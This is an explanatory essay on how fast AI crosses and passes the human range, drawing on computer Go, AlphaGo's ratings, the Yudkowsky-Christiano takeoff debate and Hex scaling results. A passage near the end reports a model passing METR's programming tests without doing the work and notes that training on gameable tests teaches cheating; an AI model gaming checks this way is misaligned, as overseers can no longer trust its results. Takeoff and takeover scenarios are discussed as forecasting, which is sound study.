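She starts with brain size, which varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10%. Doubling brain size is then a change of about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, so the doubling corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence. A standard deviation of chess skill is about 300 points, and she assumes that intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess skill, so she estimates that the doubling adds roughly 300 points.

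She calls each step problematic. People with larger brains may differ in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't show what enlarging a brain would do. The estimate also matters only if developers build AI that improves with hardware the way she supposes brains do.

### Alexander's explanations

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing until he saw Grace's data. He then looked for a way to reconcile AI's slow progress through the human range with how little human brains differ.

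Grace's point about mutations explains why people vary, but it did not satisfy him. He still thought the gap between a mouse and an average person must be immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein. If so, AI should have spent most of its development below the human range.

Another possibility is that brains are poorly suited to the tasks in question. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds a very slow one out of blocks inside the game. People who are bad at chess may likewise be using a powerful brain very inefficiently, while masters have found a way to use more of its power directly. Weak players could then be close to the worst possible level, and mice couldn't play at all.

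This fits chess, where the first complete program already played like a beginner. But it should also mean that AI crosses the human range quickly in tasks that brains are built for. Driving is such a task, since it mostly consists of recognising objects and moving around them, yet in 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

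He also considers whether AI reaches an average human level by being far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than people but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. He accepts that this happens but is surprised that the average lands within the human range so often. One of his readers gave a good explanation, which is that people compare humans with computers only when both have a chance of winning. Nobody holds a contest between them at compiling spreadsheets, which the computer would win easily, or at charming voters, which it would have had no chance of winning in 2017.

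Alexander thought the explanation that best fitted the data was that the human range really is enormous. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI takes five years to reach the chimpanzee and keeps the same pace, it will need another 45 to reach Einstein, nearly 38 of them between the village idiot and Einstein. He compares this with body size, where two kinds of blue whale can differ by more than a bacterium and an elephant do, because whales are so much bigger than everything else.

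These numbers are invented, so they show only that the explanation is possible. The explanation is also worrying, because if evolution made humans so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. AI might then take decades to cross the human range and still go far beyond it. Alexander admits that chess programs and self-driving cars hadn't behaved like this, because each improvement took a lot of work.

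### Passing the average on ARC-AGI-2

AI's more recent rise past the human average on ARC-AGI-2 looks much faster. In these visual puzzles, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60%. The best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026.

But an average doesn't show where the human range begins or ends. Suppose half of the test-takers had scored 30% and the other half 90%. Their average would be 60%, and an AI that scored 84.6% would be behind half of them. If everyone had scored between 55% and 65%, the same AI would be ahead of them all, and it would have crossed the human range in less than nine months.

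Percentiles are more informative. According to an editor's note in *Superintelligence FAQ*, GPT-4 scored better than 89% of humans on the SAT, the LSAT and the bar exam, American tests for university applicants, law school applicants and future lawyers. That places it in the upper part of the human range, though only among people who take those exams.

The puzzles are also just one kind of task, and their designers looked for ones that are easy for people and hard for AI. AI had passed most people at many other tasks before May 2025, so the nine months can't be the time it took to cross the human range in general.

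### Yudkowsky's answer in 2025

In 2025, a user of X wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the diagram with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He later confirmed that by "distance" he meant the time AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

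He added that the crossing was still short, at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or at most about five years. AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, he said. By comparison, the crossing in chess took 49 years, or about 65% of the same period.

Critics replied that five years was far longer than he had led people to expect. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted that AI would at some point leap far ahead of everything else in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Someone who had worked at his research institute, MIRI, remembered taking this to mean that AI would take a few days, weeks or months to go from being able to do almost no intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. But the prediction was about AI already capable of a sudden leap, and a defender can say that no such AI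 existed in 2025.

The percentage is also a poor defence of the diagram as a forecast. Whatever share of AI's history five years is, it gives companies and governments some time to react, and a day would give them none. Years are also a questionable unit of progress, because developers spent far more money and used far more computing power on AI in the five years before 2025 than in the 1950s. Measured in computing power, those five years would probably make up most of AI's history.

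Other defenders argued that AI was slow to cross the human range because of how developers train language models. The internet contains a vast amount of ordinary human writing to imitate, but very little by people like Einstein. A model could therefore reach an ordinary level quickly and then improve slowly, even if Einstein's brain was nearly the same as an ordinary person's. A critic answered that measured progress hadn't slowed after the early models. For instance, METR's time horizons had been growing at least as fast since GPT-4 as before it.

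Yudkowsky's two remarks also imply very different lengths for the crossing. If it took about five years, it began around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. If AI reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, the crossing had lasted about a year when he wrote, and its full length was still unknown.

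## What computer Go shows about takeoff speed

Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range. They then passed the best players by a wide margin in about two years, and one program went from random moves to superhuman play in under three days. Yudkowsky and his critics have argued for years over what this means for more general AI.

### From the first programs to AlphaGo Zero

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of a doctoral thesis on pattern recognition, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Go*. Progress was slow. In 2006, GNU Go won the full-board event at the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game-playing programs, but a later version ranked only 5 kyu on the KGS server.

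A better method, Monte Carlo tree search, appeared around that time. To judge a move, the program plays many quick games from the resulting position to the end, picking moves partly at random, and counts how often it wins. It then spends more time on the moves that have done well so far. Crazy Stone, which used this method, won the small-board event at the 2006 Olympiad. A year later, a list of results from the University of Alberta shows Crazy Stone and MoGo, which used the same method, ahead of GNU Go on the full board.

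The new programs improved steadily but still played at an amateur level. The encyclopedia article *Computer Go* records that Crazy Stone beat a 9 dan professional in 2013 with a four-stone handicap. In 2014, it lost a best-of-five match without a handicap to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6 dan amateur, though it won the first game by 1.5 points.

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to the search. The policy network was trained on about 29 million positions from the Go server KGS to predict the moves of strong amateurs. It predicted the move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. The value network was trained to estimate who was winning, using 30 million positions, each from a different game AlphaGo played against itself. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports that AlphaGo beat Fan Hui,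 the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

| Version | Results against people | DeepMind's Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017; beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 later that year | 4,858 |
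| AlphaGo Zero | No match reported | 5,185 |

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Earlier versions had started by learning from human games, but this one had only the rules and began with random moves. In each position, it used its network to guide a search, which usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. DeepMind then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

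Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the program's progress in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After three hours of training, it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it understood the basics of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and after 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match.

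AlphaGo Zero didn't learn things in the same order as people. Ladders, long chains of forcing moves that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a beginner learns, but it learned them only much later in its training.

The 5,185 rating comes from a second run, in which DeepMind trained a larger network for 40 days. That version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

### How DeepMind estimated the ratings

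The ratings in the 2016 paper come from a tournament between programs that had about five seconds a move. Such a tournament measures only the gaps between the programs, so Silver and colleagues anchored the scale to Fan Hui's published rating of 2,908. They also added the results of all ten games he played against AlphaGo, including five faster, informal games, two of which he won.

Eight wins in ten games correspond to a lead of 241 points, which would put AlphaGo at 3,149, almost exactly its published rating. But ten games is a small sample. If AlphaGo had only a 65% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of 108 points, it would still have won at least eight of the ten about a quarter of the time.

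For the 2017 paper, DeepMind ran another five-second tournament and kept the earlier ratings of AlphaGo Fan and the older programs. It also included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because, Silver and colleagues explain, "self-play bias" would otherwise have made the ratings unrealistically high. A program that learns by playing itself may become especially good at beating similar programs, so its lead over them may exaggerate its lead over other opponents.

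AlphaGo Zero's rating therefore depends on a chain of results linking it to humans through Master and AlphaGo Lee. The link between Zero and Master looks sound, since Zero's 89–11 score against Master implies a gap of 363 points and the published gap is 327. The later links are weaker, since a perfect score, such as Master's 60–0 against professionals, can't determine the size of the gap.

*Truth from zero*, a 2017 blog post, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human ratings. A 1,500-point gap implies odds of about 5,600 to 1 that the stronger player wins an even game, and nobody could play enough games to check that. Such a gap doesn't mean the best humans would need an enormous handicap, since Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against KataGo in 2026 with only a two-stone handicap.

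### Forty-eight years, two years or 36 hours

The same history gives very different speeds depending on where the clock starts.

| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First Go program, 1968 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | About 48 years |
| Monte Carlo programs overtake GNU Go on the full board, 2007 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | About 9 years |
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, October 2015 | DeepMind announces AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 2 years |
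| AlphaGo Zero makes its first random moves | AlphaGo Zero overtakes AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours |

The two-year period most resembles a takeoff, because it starts at roughly the level of a human professional and ends far beyond the best one. If Master's 60–0 run in January 2017 counts as the end, the period lasted only about 15 months. On DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo gained about 2,000 points in the two years, or 1,000 a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano puts the earlier pace at about 200 a year.

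But that description depends on what "roughly human level" means. If it means the level of an ordinary club player, the takeoff began long before 2015. Go programs improved slowly through the range of human ability before quickly surpassing it.

The 36 hours cover only training, not development. DeepMind's researchers had spent years on AlphaGo before they started the three-day run, and they used a network from a preliminary run to help choose its search settings. They then used the network from the three-day run to choose the settings for the 40-day run.

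They had also improved the design. In a comparison of networks trained on the same games, switching to a type of network developed for image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. They made both changes before the three days began, and the program couldn't have progressed as it did without them.

Training time also depends on how many computers a company can afford. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days, as many as a person playing five games a day would play in almost 2,700 years. It took about 0.4 seconds a move, so if an average game lasted 200 moves, the games would have taken about 12 years played one after another. DeepMind fitted them into three days by running many at once. With a tenth of the hardware, the same training would have taken a month.

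Training time still matters for safety, because it limits how long developers have to notice what a system can do. Someone who checked on AlphaGo Zero once a week would have seen random moves the first time and superhuman play the second. Even after years of research, if a company trains a dangerous general AI in a similar way, it may have only days between the first signs of ability and a system it can't control.

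### Human knowledge and simple tools

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that Go supports his side of a 2008 debate with Hanson about "foom", slang for a sudden, explosive growth in one AI's abilities. As Yudkowsky remembers it, Hanson thought the basic design of an AI mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialised parts, which many companies would supply.

AlphaGo Zero learned without using any of the openings and tactics people had developed over centuries, yet it played better than the versions that had learned from human games. It was also simpler, and one laboratory built it without relying on a market of suppliers. Yudkowsky thinks this weakens the idea that human knowledge is a barrier AI can pass only slowly.

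He also stresses how fast Go programs improved. His main argument for a foom had been that an AI could improve its own design, which AlphaGo did not do. Even so, in two years Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that DeepMind lost interest in the contest. He writes that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

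His description of the starting point slightly understates how strong the older programs were. It is true of even games, but Crazy Stone beat a 9 dan professional in 2013 when given a four-stone handicap. Anyone who followed handicap games would have seen programs getting closer to professional strength for years.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could improve very quickly at a narrow task. He was asking whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists already had simple, general tools that far outdo people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. In his view, AlphaGo Zero was another impressive tool of this kind.

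Hanson argued that programmers solve most real problems by combining many simple tools, and that most of the difficulty lies in managing the combination. A payroll system, for example, needs to sort names and add up wages, but most of its code deals with tax rules, sick leave and people who change jobs halfway through a month. A better way to sort names would hardly improve it. Hanson thought the best evidence about how complex a broadly capable system must be would come from systems that are broadly capable, such as the human brain.

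This is a good reply to anyone who infers from Go alone that a general AI will be simple, but it is less convincing as a reason to learn nothing from Go. One reader of the exchange pointed out that similar neural networks had already replaced complicated, hand-built programs in image recognition and Atari games, which made AlphaGo Zero the third or fourth case in a pattern. Another said they would move towards Yudkowsky's view if a long series of AI systems became more capable without becoming more complex.

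Language models have since provided evidence for each side. One fairly simple training method now produces systems that can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, which is the kind of breadth Hanson thought would take complex combinations of tools. But these systems got their breadth by learning accumulated human knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without that knowledge.

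### How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

In a 2021 online discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano objected instead that AlphaGo was a smaller jump than it seemed. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, according to a graph drawn before AlphaGo existed. By 2012, they had reached 4 or 5 dan. AlphaGo Fan was another four or five stones stronger, and Christiano attributed about one of those stones to its much larger computers.

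At that rate, programs would have been expected to reach professional level at about the time they did. The differences between professionals are also small when measured in handicap stones, so programs at that level needed little further improvement to match the best human.

He attributes the rest to how few people had been trying. Before DeepMind, there was "extremely little investment" in better Go programs, so a rich company could make quick progress by putting in far more engineering than anyone had before. He expects fewer such opportunities in technologies that matter more to the economy, because many companies are already looking for them.

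Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones. He said that Elo was the obvious measure, and that somebody might have picked stones afterwards because they made the progress look predictable. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, and that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, about 230, which is roughly what a stone is worth between strong amateurs.

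DeepMind's handicap games support that conversion at this level. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, gave Crazy Stone four stones and won 77% of the games. White kept its komi, so the handicap was worth only three free moves. A 77% win rate corresponds to another 210 Elo points, or nearly one stone, so the total gap was about four stones. The two programs' Elo ratings were 961 points apart, which is also about four stones at 230 points per stone.

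The conversion from Elo points to stones fails at higher levels of play. Christiano put AlphaGo Zero about eight stones above AlphaGo Fan, a figure that comes from dividing the Elo gap by 230. Yudkowsky was astonished, saying he wouldn't have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player couldn't give Lee Sedol nine stones. He was right to be surprised, because by the estimates given earlier, a perfect player could give a world champion only three or four actual handicap stones.

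During the discussion, Christiano also calculated the jump directly in Elo points and found it larger than he had first thought. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, so AlphaGo Zero was 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and some more for self-play bias, which left seven to nine years. His overall best guess was ten years.

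DeepMind's tournament used the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, whose rating of 1,929 was close to the one Christiano used for 2012. The next table repeats his calculation starting from 2015. The last column subtracts the time since October 2015.

| Version | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of progress at 200 points a year | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,215 | 6 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 1,810 | 9 | 9 |
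| AlphaGo Master | 2,929 | 15 | 13 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,256 | 16 | 14 |

These figures need the same corrections as Christiano's, and they also depend on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. But only very large corrections would remove a lead of this size. DeepMind broke the trend, and its lead grew over two years and several versions instead of appearing all at once.

More powerful computers explain only part of AlphaGo's improvement. AlphaGo Fan gained 250 points when it moved from one machine with 8 graphics processors to a network with 176, but later versions needed less hardware to play. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say that better chips, and then better algorithms, made the program steadily more efficient. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 100–0 using four.

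Yudkowsky also answers the argument about investment. Far more people watch financial markets than watch AI, and they have strong reasons to react early. Yet he pointed out that share prices connected to the Chinese property company Evergrande were falling sharply weeks after he had first read about its problems. If investors miss things in such a competitive market, he sees no reason to trust that AI companies will find every large improvement early enough to keep progress smooth.

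He also argues, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo contained very little that was new. Most of its parts, such as the standard methods for training neural networks, already existed, but a graph of Go strength would not have shown them as steps towards AlphaGo. An AI with 19 of the 20 ideas that a later system needs may therefore have much less than 95% of the later system's ability.

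Issawiki asks whether there was also a sudden jump inside DeepMind, and how good its second-best design was. The comparison of networks partly answers this, because it shows that each of the two main design changes added about 600 points, or three years of progress at the old rate. Outsiders saw only the finished versions, so they saw AlphaGo Zero surpass AlphaGo Lee by more than 1,400 points at once, while at least some of that gain came in smaller steps for the people building it.

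### What the two sides expect

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the wider argument, criticizes both men for choosing comparisons that suit them. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, all of which seemed to arrive suddenly. Christiano cites chess programs, ships and computers, which improved gradually. History contains plenty of both, so one more example of either kind does little to settle the argument.

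The disagreement about how long a takeoff will last is also smaller than it seems. Cotra, another AI forecaster, pointed out that Yudkowsky had allowed for a takeoff of a couple of years if it resembled the scaling-up of AlphaGo. Christiano expects a couple of years too. He and Yudkowsky differ mainly over what the world will look like before the takeoff.

Christiano predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If he is right, people would see AI transforming the economy well before it became uncontrollable. Yudkowsky thinks AI may have little economic effect until it is nearly powerful enough to take over. We can't tell from Go which of them is right, because nobody's income depended much on the strength of Go programs before AlphaGo.

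A smooth graph may not give much warning anyway. The blogger imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, hardly anyone notices. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, but people's lives depend on what the AI can do, and many of the important abilities lie between 66 and 200. (The IQs here are invented.)

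### What Go has that other tasks lack

AlphaGo Zero could learn quickly because Go is an ideal game for a computer to practice. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the game without error. Both players see the whole board, and every game has a winner. DeepMind could test each new version against the current best in 400 games and keep it only if it won more than 55% of them.

Few jobs are like Go. A program can't practise running a company by playing 4.9 million companies against each other, because nobody has an accurate simulator of customers, employees and competitors. It would also be hard to tell who won, since a manager who cuts maintenance spending may look successful for several years before the machines break down.

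Waiting for results can matter even more. Suppose each of AlphaGo Zero's practice games had been a laboratory experiment that took one day. With a thousand laboratories working at once, 4.9 million experiments would take over 13 years, and adding computers would not make each experiment shorter. A better learner might need far fewer experiments, as people do, but AlphaGo Zero's three days of training don't show that a computer can learn from few examples.

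Silver and colleagues say that their approach applies most directly to games like Go, in which nothing is hidden and one side's gain is the other's loss. It should also work fairly well for problems whose answers a computer can check, such as formal mathematical proofs and some programming tasks. The checks have to be reliable, though, because a program that practised against tests that can be gamed might mainly learn to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found ways to pass METR's programming tests without doing the work.

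Even in Go, practice against itself left KataGo with a weakness. The program learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, but it still lost to opponents who knew that it handled rings of stones badly. A general AI that learned only in simulations could have similar weaknesses, and would discover them when it first met an opponent or situation missing from the simulations.

### Ten times the computing power

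Nobody knows how close AlphaGo Zero came to perfect Go, so its ratings can't show what happens near that limit. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a simpler game where perfect play is known. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied the size of the networks and the length of training, and saved about 2,800 copies during training. He then had the copies for each board size play each other and calculated their Elo ratings. The program MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so he set its rating to zero and measured the other ratings relative to it.

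On every board, the best rating for a given amount of computing power followed the same pattern. With very little computing power, programs played no better than random. Past a certain point, each tenfold increase added about 500 Elo points, until the ratings levelled off at perfect play.

Each time the board grew by one row and one column, the gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 points, and perfect play needed seven times as much computing power. On the 9×9 board, the method reached perfect play in just under three hours on one graphics card.

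Jones had wondered whether a program's strength would jump suddenly when it discovered some key idea. He found no such jumps, though he notes that this could be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. His result also covers only one method. AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs came partly from new methods, which can make a program stronger without more computing power.

The table shows what the middle part of his pattern implies for a program playing against another that has one unit of computing power.

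| Computing power | Rating lead | Extra points per extra unit of computing power | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 500 | 56 | 18 to 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.6 | 316 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.56 | 5,600 to 1 |

A sceptic about fast takeoff can point to the third column, where every further 500 points takes ten times as much computing power as the last 500. If intelligence behaves like skill at Hex, an AI that kept adding computers would soon find another improvement too expensive.

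Someone who expects a fast takeoff can answer with the last column. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds by about 18, so the odds grow slightly faster than computing power. Measured this way, returns don't diminish until the program gets close to perfect play.

Jones offers a simple model of why this might happen. Suppose each player draws one random number for each unit of computing power it has, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. In Hex, a program with twice its opponent's computing power also wins about two-thirds of games. Perhaps more computing power lets a program search more strategies, and the best one it finds decides the game. Jones says the similarity between the model and the Hex results could be a coincidence.

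Both columns describe the same programs, so the Hex results can't settle whether returns to intelligence diminish. That depends on what the extra skill is used for. In a single game, going from odds of 316 to 1 to odds of 5,600 to 1 hardly matters, because the stronger program was already nearly certain to win. If the program had to win 1,000 games in a row, its chance of doing so would rise from about 4% to about 84%.

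The argument that performance can have a ceiling is harder to dispute. Once two programs both play Hex perfectly, a million times more computing power gives neither an advantage. Whether this matters for general AI depends on how far performance can rise above the human level in the tasks that give someone power.

### When AI improves AI

A takeoff could be much faster than AlphaGo's if AI did the research that produces better AI. AlphaGo Zero's training included only a small part of that feedback loop. As the program got stronger, it produced better practice games, which made it stronger still. But people still had to invent better learning methods and design faster chips, and they worked at human speed.

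AlphaGo Zero fed its own improvements back into its training, but its progress still slowed. The first run took 36 hours to get from random moves to the level of AlphaGo Lee. The second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days, and its final version was about 1,450 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. An AI with this kind of feedback doesn't necessarily keep accelerating.

Christiano accepts that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI grew the way AlphaGo Zero's play did, but he doubts that it will. He expects an AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before one that is great at it, and to already speed up research.

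He suggests asking of each AI system how long it would take to set off runaway improvement. His rough guess is that this time halves every year. Getting from two years down to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so an AI that could do it in two years would exist about 13 years before one that could do it in two hours. The first would have finished long before anyone built the second, so a two-hour takeoff would never happen.

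Yudkowsky agrees that the slower system would come first, but he doesn't accept that it would come more than two years earlier. He thinks one missing idea separated AlphaGo from the programs before it. If the same is true of these two systems, researchers could go from the slower to the faster one in months. The argument depends on whether AI's ability to do research will improve smoothly, and Go provides no direct evidence about that because no Go program has done research.

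AI that does research would mainly shorten the two years between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero. Suppose AI could have done all of DeepMind's thinking and programming almost instantly. The 40-day training run would still have taken 40 days on the same computers, and the researchers would still have had to wait for any earlier run they needed to learn from. If they had needed three 40-day runs in a row, the two years would have shrunk to four months. Going faster would have required more computers or a method that needed less training.

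To find out whether this has begun, researchers would have to measure how much sooner a laboratory gets the same result when its staff use AI. A faster rise in benchmark scores isn't enough evidence, because companies have also been spending more money and using more computing power. Nor is the amount of code AI writes, if staff spend most of their time waiting for experiments or deciding which ones to run.
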